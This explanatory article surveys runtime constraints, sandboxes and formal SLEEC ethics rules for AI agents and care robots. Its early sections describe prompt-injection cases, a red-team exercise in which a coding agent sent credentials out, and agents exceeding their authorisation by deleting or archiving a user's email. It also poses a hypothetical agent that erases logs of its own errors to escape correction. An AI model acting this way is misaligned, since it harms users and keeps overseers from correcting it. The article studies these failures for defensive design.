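# Adaptive ethical constraints and sandboxing for autonomous AI agents

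## What are runtime constraints and sandboxes for?

An AI agent is a language model, or another automated decision-maker, that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions over many steps. It may run commands on a computer, answer email, issue refunds or steer a robot. Engineers limit an agent in two main ways while it works. Runtime constraints check each action against rules before the action takes effect. A sandbox confines the agent to an environment where some actions are impossible. Both are now ordinary product features. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made automated checks the default for its programming agent, Claude Code, on four subscription plans. Anthropic said most of its Claude apps would follow from late October (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

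### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program, the harness, which passes information to the model and carries out what the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an action, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a final answer.

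To delete a file, the model proposes the deletion and the harness performs it. Every runtime limit depends on this separation, because it lets a separate program refuse a proposed action before the harness executes it.

The loop also explains why an agent's errors do more harm than a chatbot's. A chatbot's wrong answer stays on the screen until somebody acts on it, but an agent may act on its own error immediately, in its next tool call. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* describes an agent asked to find an old email. It finds nothing, so it changes its search script, which then fails because a software component is missing. The agent installs the component, which conflicts with another, so it alters more of the system to fix the conflict. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but the agent could end up reinstalling everything without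 asking the user.

### Why agents take dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four reasons for a dangerous action:

- Overeager help. The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tell of a user, Emily, who asks an agent which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. It returns a list of suggestions, and along the way it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails.
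- An honest mistake. The agent misjudges what its action will affect. In one case from Anthropic's incident log a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. That job could have belonged to a colleague.
- Prompt injection. Somebody plants text in material the agent reads, and the text redirects the agent from the user's task. An email might contain a line telling any assistant that opens it to forward the user's invoices to a stranger.
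- A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own. An agent that tidied a company's log files and removed the entries about its own errors, so that nobody would correct it, would fit the description. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot where a specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

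There is decent evidence that agents overstep their instructions at least as readily when nobody is attacking them as they do under prompt injection, which gets much of the attention. Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks derived from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They ran four models in three harnesses, and the agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 23.5% when the pressure to overstep came from ordinary circumstances and 17.6% when it came from a planted malicious instruction. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference (19.1% against 19.3%). Because every task derives from a case that had already gone wrong, the 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use, and the comparison between ordinary and malicious pressure is more informative.

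Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found something similar in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was permitted to touch. The agent never overstepped when the prompt included this statement, but did so 17.1% of the time when it was missing. People seldom write such a statement when they delegate a chore.

A filter that searches for hostile text will miss all of this, because an overeager agent has read nothing hostile. A check on the action itself can stop a deletion even if no one knows which of the four causes produced it.

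### Judging an action and confining an agent

A policy is the set of rules that allow, forbid or require particular actions. A runtime constraint is a limit that applies while the agent is working, unlike a disposition trained into the model beforehand. An adaptive constraint is a runtime constraint whose content, or whose result for a given action, changes with the task, the people involved or the circumstances.

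The policy is usually applied by a reference monitor, a component outside the agent that checks every action and that the agent cannot bypass. The idea comes from computer security work of the early 1970s. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a version for agents. When the agent proposes a tool call *t*, the monitor suspends it and works out the state it would produce, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where *s* is the current state of whatever the policy concerns. The policy is a function Π that assigns Allow or Block to every state. If Π(*s′*) is Allow, the call runs and *s′* becomes the current state. If Π(*s′*) is Block, the monitor discards *s′* and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try another way. Because the state carries over from one call to the next, a policy can also forbid combinations of individually harmless steps, such as reading a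 salary file and then emailing someone outside the company.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, makes explicit that the agent may propose calls but may not alter the policy or issue approvals. It also makes explicit that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy, even one that would have been obvious to a person.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs, networks and credentials an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in which the user defines which directories and network hosts the agent can access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts supervising what an agent does with supervising what it is able to do. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether through a user's carelessness, a model finding an unexpected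 workaround or an attack.

Suppose a student asks an agent to free some space on a laptop, and the agent proposes to delete a folder called "drafts_old". A monitor enforcing a runtime constraint checks whether the student asked for deletions or only for advice, whether there is another copy, and whether the folder belongs to somebody else. Depending on what it finds, it lets the call run, blocks it, or holds it until the student confirms. In a sandbox, the result depends only on whether the folder is in a directory open to the agent. The deletion fails outside those directories, even if the student wants the folder gone, and succeeds inside them, even if the folder holds the only copy of a thesis.

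A constraint checks whether an action is appropriate, while a sandbox limits which actions are possible, appropriate or not. The check can be wrong, and a sandbox can have gaps, as it did in the incidents of summer 2026.

### Possible, authorised, acceptable

Discussions of agent safety often merge three questions. Is the action technically possible? Did the user authorise it? Is it ethically acceptable?

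Suppose the same folder is on a company server and contains workers' complaints about a dangerous machine. The day before a safety inspection, a manager with full rights over the server tells an agent to delete it. The deletion is possible and authorised, but plainly wrong. A sandbox that allows changes to the folder would not prevent it, and neither would a check that tests only whether the action matches the user's wishes.

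The case of Emily's inbox is nearly the reverse. The agent could delete her emails but was not authorised to, and the ones it deleted were promotions, so no harm followed. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent still wronged her because it eroded her control over what is done in her name, and because at work she may have to answer for what it does. This seems right, and it matters for testing. In AuthorizationBench, 36.6% of the overstepping occurred in tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm, so a test that scores only harm would have passed those runs.

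*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a valid permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount. Ordinary access-control software allows any refund under the limit. It cannot tell whether a given refund needs a manager's decision or the customer's consent, or whether the company has temporarily suspended refunds. A human clerk would often stop and check. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out how much organisations rely on this kind of restraint. Employees hold back from many things they are able and formally permitted to do, out of professional judgement or because they answer to a supervisor and could lose their jobs. Software has none of these restraints, so somebody has to build a substitute.

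The distinction also affects what should happen when a check flags an action. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, gives the model four options: act, ask for permission, request missing information, or refuse because the action is harmful, prohibited or fundamentally inappropriate. The model is told not to refuse merely because it lacks permission. Asking Emily would have solved the problem with her inbox, but the other problem would have remained whatever the manager answered.

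Authorisation is easier to check than ethical acceptability, because there is at least a request to compare the action with. For ethical acceptability, researchers have tried, among other things, SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms in the form "when this, do that, unless". Writing a norm down does not guarantee protection because, as Shajari notes, a system cannot reliably enforce a requirement it cannot reliably observe, and many social and ethical requirements are of that sort.

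### What a limit at runtime adds to training

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions, and the training works fairly well. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When an attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt to the failures, the figure was 5–6%. That is a good result for a model, but it would be a poor one for a security barrier. Training changes how a model tends to behave but doesn't limit what it could do with the access it has.

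Some attacks are hard for even a well-trained model to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work and included an instruction to send credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, a model that follows its user's intentions had no reason to refuse. A block on outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer no matter who requested it.

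Training also comes too early to account for local or recent facts. Nobody at the developer knows whose folder "drafts_old" is, or that a shop lowered its refund limit this morning. A policy outside the model can include such facts the same day, without retraining. Tasks with many steps raise another difficulty. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Thinker to Society* that defences designed for training or for single exchanges can miss an attack that lies dormant in an agent's memory or works through the intermediate steps of a plan.

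### Why a fixed rule is not enough

Nearly everything that engineers now build around agents is based on two older principles, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called least privilege and complete mediation. Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or an error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Agents do not always meet that second standard. In January 2026, according to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covered only the agent's own tool for running commands, and tools from other suppliers had to enforce their own limits.

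Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires. That holds for a payroll program, but a general-purpose agent may book a flight in the morning and clear out a disk in the afternoon. If the agent can never delete files, it can't do the second job, and if it can always delete them, the user's inbox is unprotected. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor that can defer its decision, argues more generally that whether an action is authorised often depends on an intention that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or block must either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through.

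The same tool call can be appropriate in one context and inappropriate in another. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) lists five things that determine whether an action is appropriate: who made the request, who receives the result, whose information is involved, what exactly the request is for, and under what authority. For example, sending a tax return to one's accountant may be appropriate when sending it to a stranger is not, even though only the address differs. Circumstances can also change during a task. Shajari imagines a trading agent whose owners tested and approved it for ordinary market conditions. A severe disruption removes the grounds for that approval, even though the model, its tools and its credentials have not changed.

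These are the reasons for making constraints adaptive, for example through contextual policies, which a system generates for one task from the user's request. However, a check that weighs the circumstances can misjudge them, whereas a fixed rule, such as one against sending files outside the company, applies whatever justification comes with the request. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* warns that an attacker who cannot change the facts of a request may still manipulate the judgement of whether it is legitimate.

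## How can an ethical principle become a rule enforced at runtime?

Engineers first tried this with military robots. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built an "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone. It sat between the program that chose the drone's actions and the hardware that carried them out, and it checked only the use of lethal force. The governor tested each proposed attack against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules for that mission. If the attack broke none of them, the governor checked whether any rule required it, and then searched for a way to carry it out that kept the expected harm to bystanders within a limit. It blocked any attack that failed at any stage. In one test the drone came upon enemy soldiers at a funeral, and its control program ordered an attack. The governor blocked it because a cemetery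 counts as cultural property.

The mission rules could change with every operation, but changing a prohibition from the laws of war required two-key permission. Arkin later told Robohub, a robotics news site, that he believed the same design would suit service robots and that his group had already developed a version for health care.

The normative supervisor is a similar idea for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results. Such an agent learns which actions bring rewards, but it has no explicit rules. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, put a theorem prover inside the agent's control loop. The supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into a formal logic of duties and permissions, and the prover works out which duties apply. The logic is defeasible,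 meaning that new facts can overturn a conclusion, as when a duty to keep an appointment lapses because somebody needs an ambulance. Neufeld and colleagues wanted the supervisor to handle changing values and situations where no available action satisfies every norm. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the same supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. In that role, it shapes how the agent tends to act and is no longer a runtime constraint.

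Arkin could take many of his prohibitions from existing law. But no treaty covers when a care robot should wake a sleeping patient, so somebody has to write that rule before it can be enforced.

### From a principle to a rule

In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for writing such rules, which are known as SLEEC rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

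A group of ethicists, lawyers, engineers and prospective users starts from a principle, such as autonomy. Autonomy can't be measured directly, so the group picks an observable proxy for it, in this case the person's assent. The group links this proxy to the robot's ability to recognise a spoken answer before writing the rule. Under the rule, a robot that finds the person on the floor must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time. The group then checks for conflicts with other rules, revises and repeats. If the group can't find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, Calinescu and colleagues want the project stopped, which they consider a good outcome.

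Dignity takes more interpretation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a humanoid robot that supports patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre, and marks each clause with the principles it serves and those it sacrifices. Dignity mostly appears as respectful treatment, such as closing the door for a patient who cares about privacy. At mealtimes the robot should gently wake a sleeping patient, which the paper records as a gain for the patient's health and a loss of dignity. If the patient is in REM sleep, the robot lets the patient sleep and informs a nurse.

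These markings are judgements, and informed people disagree about them. One rule forbids the robot to share medical data without the patient's consent. Of the four experts who reviewed the rules, two thought this protected autonomy, while another thought it merely followed the law, and De Sanctis and colleagues sided with the latter. The robot behaves the same either way, though the label could matter to someone who later wants to weaken the rule. (Whose values should decide is a dispute of its own.)

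### Exceptions to exceptions

A SLEEC rule consists of a trigger with a default duty, followed by any number of hedge clauses, each stating a condition and usually a replacement duty. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) translates this format into logic using the standard example, in which a nursing home resident asks a robot to open the curtains. By default, the robot opens them. If the resident is undressed, it leaves them closed and explains why. If the resident is undressed and highly distressed, it opens them.

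The word "unless" on its own cancels a default duty when the exception applies, but leaves open what replaces it. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that Ana will attend if she is not in Rome. It suggests, but doesn't strictly imply, that she will stay away if she is in Rome, because she might join by video. The "in which case" part of a hedge clause specifies what happens instead.

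Take a rule whose trigger is C₀ and whose default duty is O₀, with two exceptions C₁ and C₂ that carry the duties O₁ and O₂. Troquard and colleagues treat each exception as an exception to the clause just before it. This gives three cases:

- C₀ is true and C₁ is false: the duty is O₀.
- C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false: the duty is O₁.
- C₀, C₁ and C₂ are all true: the duty is O₂.

If C₁ is false, C₂ has no effect. This is harmless in the curtains example, because a resident who is distressed but fully dressed still gets the curtains opened under the default duty.

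Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, interpret the same format differently. In their language, the last exception takes priority and applies whenever its condition is true, whether or not the earlier ones hold. Calinescu and colleagues also follow this interpretation, and Troquard and colleagues mention it in a footnote as a possible alternative.

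The two readings can give different results for the same rule. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts recording, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C, in which case it has no duty. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) borrows this rule but applies the nested reading. At 40 °C with nobody nearby, the drone has no duty under the original reading but must sound the alarm under the nested one, because the heat is only an exception to flying home. An unnecessary alarm is harmless, but the lawyers and ethicists who helped design the language preferred the "unless" format for its readability, and they could easily approve a rule under one reading that the machine executes under the other.

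### A patient in pain

The care robot's exercise rule shows how much can hang on this. During training time, in paraphrase, it runs:

- When the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case offer encouragement,
- unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask on the screen how to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case announce that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

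De Sanctis and colleagues use the nested reading. The table shows the duty under that reading, and under the other one, for seven patients who have all stopped exercising.

| The patient's state | Duty on the nested reading | Duty if the last true exception wins |
|---|---|---|
| All repetitions done, no encouragement so far, no pain | Next exercise after one minute | Next exercise after one minute |
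| Too few repetitions, no encouragement so far, no pain | Encourage | Encourage |
| Too few repetitions, already encouraged, no pain | Ask on the screen | Ask on the screen |
| Too few repetitions, already encouraged, in pain | Suspend and alert the nurse | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| Too few repetitions, no encouragement so far, in pain | Encourage | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| All repetitions done, in pain | Next exercise after one minute | Suspend and alert the nurse |
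| All repetitions done after encouragement, no pain | Next exercise after one minute | Ask on the screen |

The worrying case is the sixth patient, who has done everything the programme asked and is now in pain. The rule still requires the robot to present another exercise, because its condition about physical problems applies only when the patient has done too few repetitions. None of the other eight rules covers this case either.

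De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately, so that the robot would respond in proportion and try encouragement before interrupting a session. This lets it tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem. That is a reasonable defence of the fifth row, where the patient stopped early and the nurse comes one step later, but not of the sixth, where the patient has finished every repetition and so has shown no lack of motivation. They also say that the robot's ordinary mission program, outside the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe physical problems. A real robot might therefore call the nurse anyway, but the SLEEC rules would neither describe nor check that protection.

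Switching to the other reading would fix the sixth row but break the seventh, where the robot would ask a patient who responded well to encouragement how to continue instead of showing the next exercise. A better fix is probably to add a separate rule that suspends the session and alerts the nurse whenever the exercises cause a physical problem, and to limit the exercise rule to patients without such a problem. Without that limit, both rules would fire at once, and the robot would have to suspend the session and show the next exercise.

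The mealtime rule has the same structure, with milder consequences. Its last exception is to alert the nurse if the patient risks hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). If the exceptions are read as nested, this one applies only to a patient in REM sleep. An at-risk patient who is awake gets a reminder to eat, which may well be the right treatment, but someone skimming the rule would expect the nurse to be alerted.

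### Looking for mistakes before the robot runs

Software can find some of these errors in advance. Calinescu and colleagues describe two tools and try them on the home robot. The first tool compares rules in pairs. A second rule for that robot requires an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the person falls, declines help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the fall rule still forbids a call for another three minutes, so the robot cannot follow both rules. The conflict was resolved by cutting the ban to one minute.

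The second tool, which examines the rule set as a whole, found a more serious problem. To protect autonomy, the rule forbade the robot to call for help if the person did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never summon help for the person who most needs it. In the repaired version, the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent.

To find the second error, the tool needs the rules and two lists written by people, one of things the robot must never do and one of things it must remain able to do. It can then detect that a rule set permits a listed harm or blocks a listed purpose, but it cannot detect a harm that nobody listed.

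De Sanctis and colleagues ran their rules on random inputs, searched for rules that could never fire or that contradicted each other, and stated invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. One invariant is that the robot never has duties to open and to close the door at the same time. An invariant against showing an exercise to a patient with a physical problem would have immediately exposed the error in the sixth row of the table, but again, someone has to think of including it.

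### How the enforcer works

De Sanctis and colleagues' system, SLEEC@run.time, wraps a separate program, the enforcer, around the robot. The system runs a loop that engineers of self-adjusting systems have used for two decades: monitor, analyse, plan, execute.

1. Monitor. The enforcer collects readings through the robot's own interfaces, such as the repetition count from the camera and the heart rate from the patient's smartwatch. It converts them into the conditions that the rules mention. Here "not exercising" and "too few repetitions" become true.
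2. Analyse. The change in conditions triggers one step of the formal model of the rules. All the rules run in parallel, and for each one the model determines which clause applies, if any.
3. Plan. The output of that step is a set of duties, possibly with delays, deadlines or fallbacks. In this case there is one, to encourage the patient.
4. Execute. The enforcer translates the duty into tasks, such as speaking a sentence, and sends them to the part of the robot that schedules its behaviour. That part runs them ahead of whatever it had planned, once the robot is in a state where a change of behaviour is safe.

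The formal model is an abstract state machine. Its state is a list of current values, such as whether the patient is exercising and whether the robot has encouraged the patient. Its program is a set of instructions of the form "if this condition holds, make these changes". Each SLEEC rule becomes a chain of these instructions with mutually exclusive conditions, so at most one clause of the rule can apply. The model is executable, so the same file the engineers tested runs alongside the robot, and nobody has to risk changing the rules by rewriting them in another programming language.

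Unlike a reference monitor, this enforcer reacts to changes in circumstances rather than to proposed actions, and it can order an action that the robot had not planned, such as alerting a nurse. This is an advantage because many ethical failures are omissions. However, the enforcer doesn't inspect every action, so it won't respond if the robot's own program does something harmful while no rule's conditions hold. It also relies on the robot to carry out the duties it assigns.

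To add, remove or change a rule, the experts revise the written version, which a compiler can turn into a new model. The engineers then check the model and upload it to the server that runs the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues designed the server to accept a new model while the robot is working, without changes to the rest of the enforcer, so a centre could add a rule about visitors in the afternoon without retraining or reprogramming the robot. This works smoothly if the new rule uses conditions that the monitor already supplies and duties that the robot can already perform. The repaired fall rule would not meet these conditions, because the robot would need a new ability to tell whether a person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting an answer.

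### What the experiments tested

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases for the nine rules, each with random values for the conditions, and recorded the duty that the rules, on the nested reading, should produce in each case. A small wheeled robot with a cheap onboard computer sent these values in place of real sensor readings to the enforcer, which ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi. The enforcer produced the expected duty in all 750 cases.

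After conditions changed, the duty took an average of 76.1 milliseconds to arrive, and never more than 104. The engine that evaluates the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that on average, and most of the rest was spent passing messages and preparing requests. This delay hardly matters for a robot that talks to patients and fetches meals.

To test how the engine scales, the researchers built 110 synthetic rule sets, ranging from 10 to 60 rules with 2 to 20 clauses each, and ran 50 tests on every one. The engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07), so doubling the clauses about quadruples the time. The largest rule set from the literature that they considered, 39 rules for a self-driving car, corresponds to about 15 milliseconds, and even 60 rules with four to six clauses each took less than 300 milliseconds. Troquard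 and colleagues had proved that determining what follows from an arbitrary set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Enforcement is simpler because the monitor has already set every condition to true or false by the time the enforcer runs, and the engine only has to find the clause that applies.

So the software executes the rules correctly and fast enough. However, the perfect score means less than it may seem to, because the expected answers came from the same rules, interpreted the same way. If the robot showed the next exercise to the patient who has finished every repetition and is in pain, the test would count that as a success.

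Another of the nine rules, as published, seems to contain an obvious error. It covers a patient who cares about privacy and is ready to train, but whose room is too warm to close the door. The robot should ask permission to keep the door open, but under the final hedge clause it does nothing if it has not asked for permission. Taken literally, the robot can ask only after it has already asked, so the session never starts. This may well be a misprint that does not appear in the running model. Still, three of the four expert reviewers helped revise this rule, and a test that takes its expected answer from the rule would not catch the error.

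All four reviewers were academics in or near computer science who had published on SLEEC rules. A physiotherapist or a nurse might have quickly spotted the case of the patient in pain. The home robot project by Calinescu and colleagues did better in this respect, because the robot's designers worked out the use cases with prospective users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

De Sanctis and colleagues also ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which chose the right responses. The prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it lacks the one-minute rest before the next exercise and could not apply the part of the mealtime rule that alerts the nurse if the patient has not woken within five minutes.

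Missing rules are harder to test for than mistaken ones. De Sanctis and colleagues define an ethically acceptable state as one where no rule's conditions hold. This assumes the rule set is complete, and they acknowledge that theirs may not be. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance, and they list how a group could tell that its rules are sufficient as an open problem. At present a group stops when its members have no more objections, so the stopping point depends a good deal on who the members are.

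### From sensor readings to ethical concepts

Every condition in a SLEEC rule needs a value. The 750 tests simply assigned one, but on a working robot the monitor has to derive it. The language of Getir Yaman and colleagues treats the value of each measured condition as always immediately available. That is reasonable for a room's temperature, but they note that the system may have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice.

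Even for simple conditions, someone has to decide when they are met. In the care robot's rules, a room is "too warm" at 26 °C or above, a threshold someone chose. "Physical issues resulting from the exercises" has no such threshold. The robot has only a camera, a smartwatch and what the patient tells it, so it may not detect a sore knee if the patient hides the pain. The enforcer would then do the wrong thing even though the rule was sound and it executed the rule correctly.

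A true-or-false condition also leaves out how certain the system is. Arkin's governor gave each target identification a certainty score and held back when the score was below a set threshold, although the design assumed that good identification would be possible. SLEEC rules could similarly require a minimum confidence, since the language allows numerical measures, but the published care rules don't.

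How a program handles missing information also matters. When Troquard and colleagues programmed the curtains rule, they used a common convention under which the program treats any fact it cannot establish as false. If the camera fails, the robot has no evidence that the resident is dressed, so it keeps the curtains closed, which protects privacy. But it also has no evidence of distress, so the same convention works against a resident who is distressed. Under the repaired fall rule, the robot calls for help if it cannot establish that the person is responsive, which happens to be the safer error. Whoever words a condition therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, what the robot does when a sensor breaks.

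A proxy can also misrepresent its principle even when it is measured correctly. A microphone may accurately pick up a yes from a person with a cognitive impairment who didn't understand the question, or a no that someone who has just fallen says out of embarrassment. Calinescu and colleagues add a problem of timing. A robot updates its picture of the world several times a second, whereas a person gives consent once and may need to renew it after days or weeks, so the designers must decide how long a yes remains valid.

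Agents that work only with software avoid some of this difficulty, because a rule can directly use database fields such as the amount of a refund or the name on an account. But it is as hard for them to establish whether a customer understood the terms before agreeing to them as it is in a care home.

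## Which constraints should adapt, and who may change them?

Engineers use the word "adaptive" for at least four different things, and a good argument for one may be a poor argument for another. An example helps to separate them. Irene, a patient with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre, has a care robot that stores her blood-sugar readings. Her son Paul calls and asks the robot for this week's readings. The rules De Sanctis and colleagues wrote for such a robot forbid it to share medical data without the patient's consent.

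### Four kinds of adaptation

A fixed rule with exceptions already adapts in a limited way. The robot refuses Paul unless Irene has consented, and it might also make an exception for an ambulance crew if she is unconscious. Its response depends on the circumstances, but the wording of the rule stays the same. The rule's authors chose every exception before the robot arrived, so anyone who reads the rule can predict what the robot will do.

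When a rule is tuned to a person's preferences, that person fills in the details. Irene might let Paul see her blood sugar but not her weight, while the man in the next room might want his family to know nothing. Relatives also disagree about privacy. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* reports interviews with people without siblings about monitoring their older parents from afar. One participant thought privacy protection unnecessary between relatives, while another compared constant monitoring to a boarding school. Many put a parent's wishes above the parent's health. The older adults in *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* readily accepted robots that help with medication or exercise, but were warier of robots that monitor them or handle sensitive information. It would therefore be a mistake to guess Irene's preferences from what families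 usually want.

A negotiated compromise combines several people's preferences. Paul wants daily figures because he is afraid Irene will collapse, Irene wants to be left alone, and the nurse wants fewer phone calls. They might settle on a weekly summary, plus an alert if a reading is dangerous. That could well be the best outcome for everyone, but Irene started with a right to refuse, and the negotiation turned it into one preference among three.

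Revising a rule from experience changes its wording. After Irene has approved ten of Paul's requests, the robot could stop asking her and send the figures automatically. This would save her some trouble, but she agreed only to those ten disclosures. If she later fell out with Paul, the robot would keep sending him the figures.

### The argument against fixing ethics in advance

Autili, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that designers cannot settle a system's ethics before people start using it, because ethical expectations vary between people and change over time. They criticize SLEEC rules and robots built around a single ethical theory for assuming that these expectations are stable, largely shared and predictable. Their running example is an environmental monitoring drone that has to balance data quality against battery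 life, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people living nearby. How much disturbance is acceptable may depend on the season, the place and the mood of the local community.

Autili and colleagues argue that more research before launch would not remove the problem. Engineers can complete an ordinary requirement that is incomplete, but an ethical requirement can remain uncertain even when stated explicitly, because it has no single correct interpretation. Autili and colleagues call this ethical uncertainty. For example, Irene and Paul could sincerely disagree about what the explicit requirement "Respect the patient's privacy" means.

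Autili and colleagues build their proposal on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the non-negotiable limits set by law, regulation and safety, and soft ethics covers the choices left open within those limits. For the drone, aviation rules are hard, and the balance between data quality and privacy is soft. For soft choices, they want the system to learn people's preferences while it runs, detect conflicts between them, negotiate a compromise and record its reasons. The negotiation should keep values such as privacy and sustainability separate instead of adding them into one score. Designers would still write requirements in advance, but these "meta-requirements" would govern how the system collects and updates preferences and keeps the result within the hard limits.

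None of this exists yet. Autili and colleagues say they offer a research agenda rather than a concrete solution. They leave open how a system can learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it, and how it can account for people who are affected but cannot take part. Existing negotiation software is not much help, because it mostly handles bargaining over prices and assumes that preferences are well defined and comparable.

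### The case for a fixed floor

In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for a short list of absolute prohibitions that "no amount of clever argument can override". Candidates include deceiving people and evading human oversight. Reif thinks that rules buried in long documents become negotiable, and that the public cannot tell when a company has broken them. The human supervisor responsible for the AI would decide how to handle conduct that is objectionable only in some cases.

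A fixed rule has clear advantages in Irene's case. Everyone knows beforehand what the robot will do, and if the robot discloses something, an investigator can compare the disclosure with the rule. The rule also holds however persuasive the caller is, which matters because the caller may not be Paul.

Short principles are harder to enforce than they look, though. Another of Reif's candidates is "Do not cause harm." If Irene's blood sugar is dangerously low and she wants nobody to know, both silence and disclosure might harm her. Somebody has to interpret the principle, and a clever argument can influence that interpretation. A floor works better when it consists of rules whose violations a monitor can recognise. A specific rule such as "Send no medical data to a number that Irene has not approved" leaves a caller little to argue about.

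*Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes Aegis, a system with a very strict fixed floor. Aegis seals its ethics policy cryptographically when the agent first starts. It checks every outgoing action against the policy and shuts the agent down after a verified violation. Anyone who wants to amend the policy, including the developer, needs approval from a quorum of validators, and the system must announce the new version publicly. In controlled trials, the median delay in releasing an action was about 9.4 milliseconds.

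The resulting proofs show only that the agent complied with the sealed policy, not that it could not have acted unethically, as Mazzocchetti claims. If De Sanctis and colleagues had sealed their exercise rule this way, they would also have sealed the clause that has the robot show another exercise to a patient in pain. Shutting down is not always safe either, since a care robot that has shut down cannot call an ambulance.

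Autili and colleagues never propose to negotiate over hard ethics, which is a good reply to those who defend a floor of fixed constraints. Above that floor, a fixed rule is not neutral either, because it imposes its writer's preferences on people the writer never consulted.

The defenders can also fairly reply that meta-requirements are themselves fixed rules. Before the drone takes off, somebody has to decide who takes part in the negotiation, whose feedback counts and what nobody may trade away, so the proposal still needs some of the foresight that designers supposedly lack. Negotiation also favours people who are good at it, which puts a patient with dementia at a disadvantage, as well as a passer-by under the drone who may not know that a negotiation is taking place.

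So each side accepts that some constraints should be fixed and others adjustable, but they disagree about which. A sensible test is who would be harmed by a mistake and whether anyone could undo it. Irene should be free to change how often Paul gets a summary, because she bears the consequences and can change her mind next week. The requirement of her consent should stay fixed, because nobody can take back a disclosure and the people who would gain from loosening the requirement are mostly not the ones it would harm.

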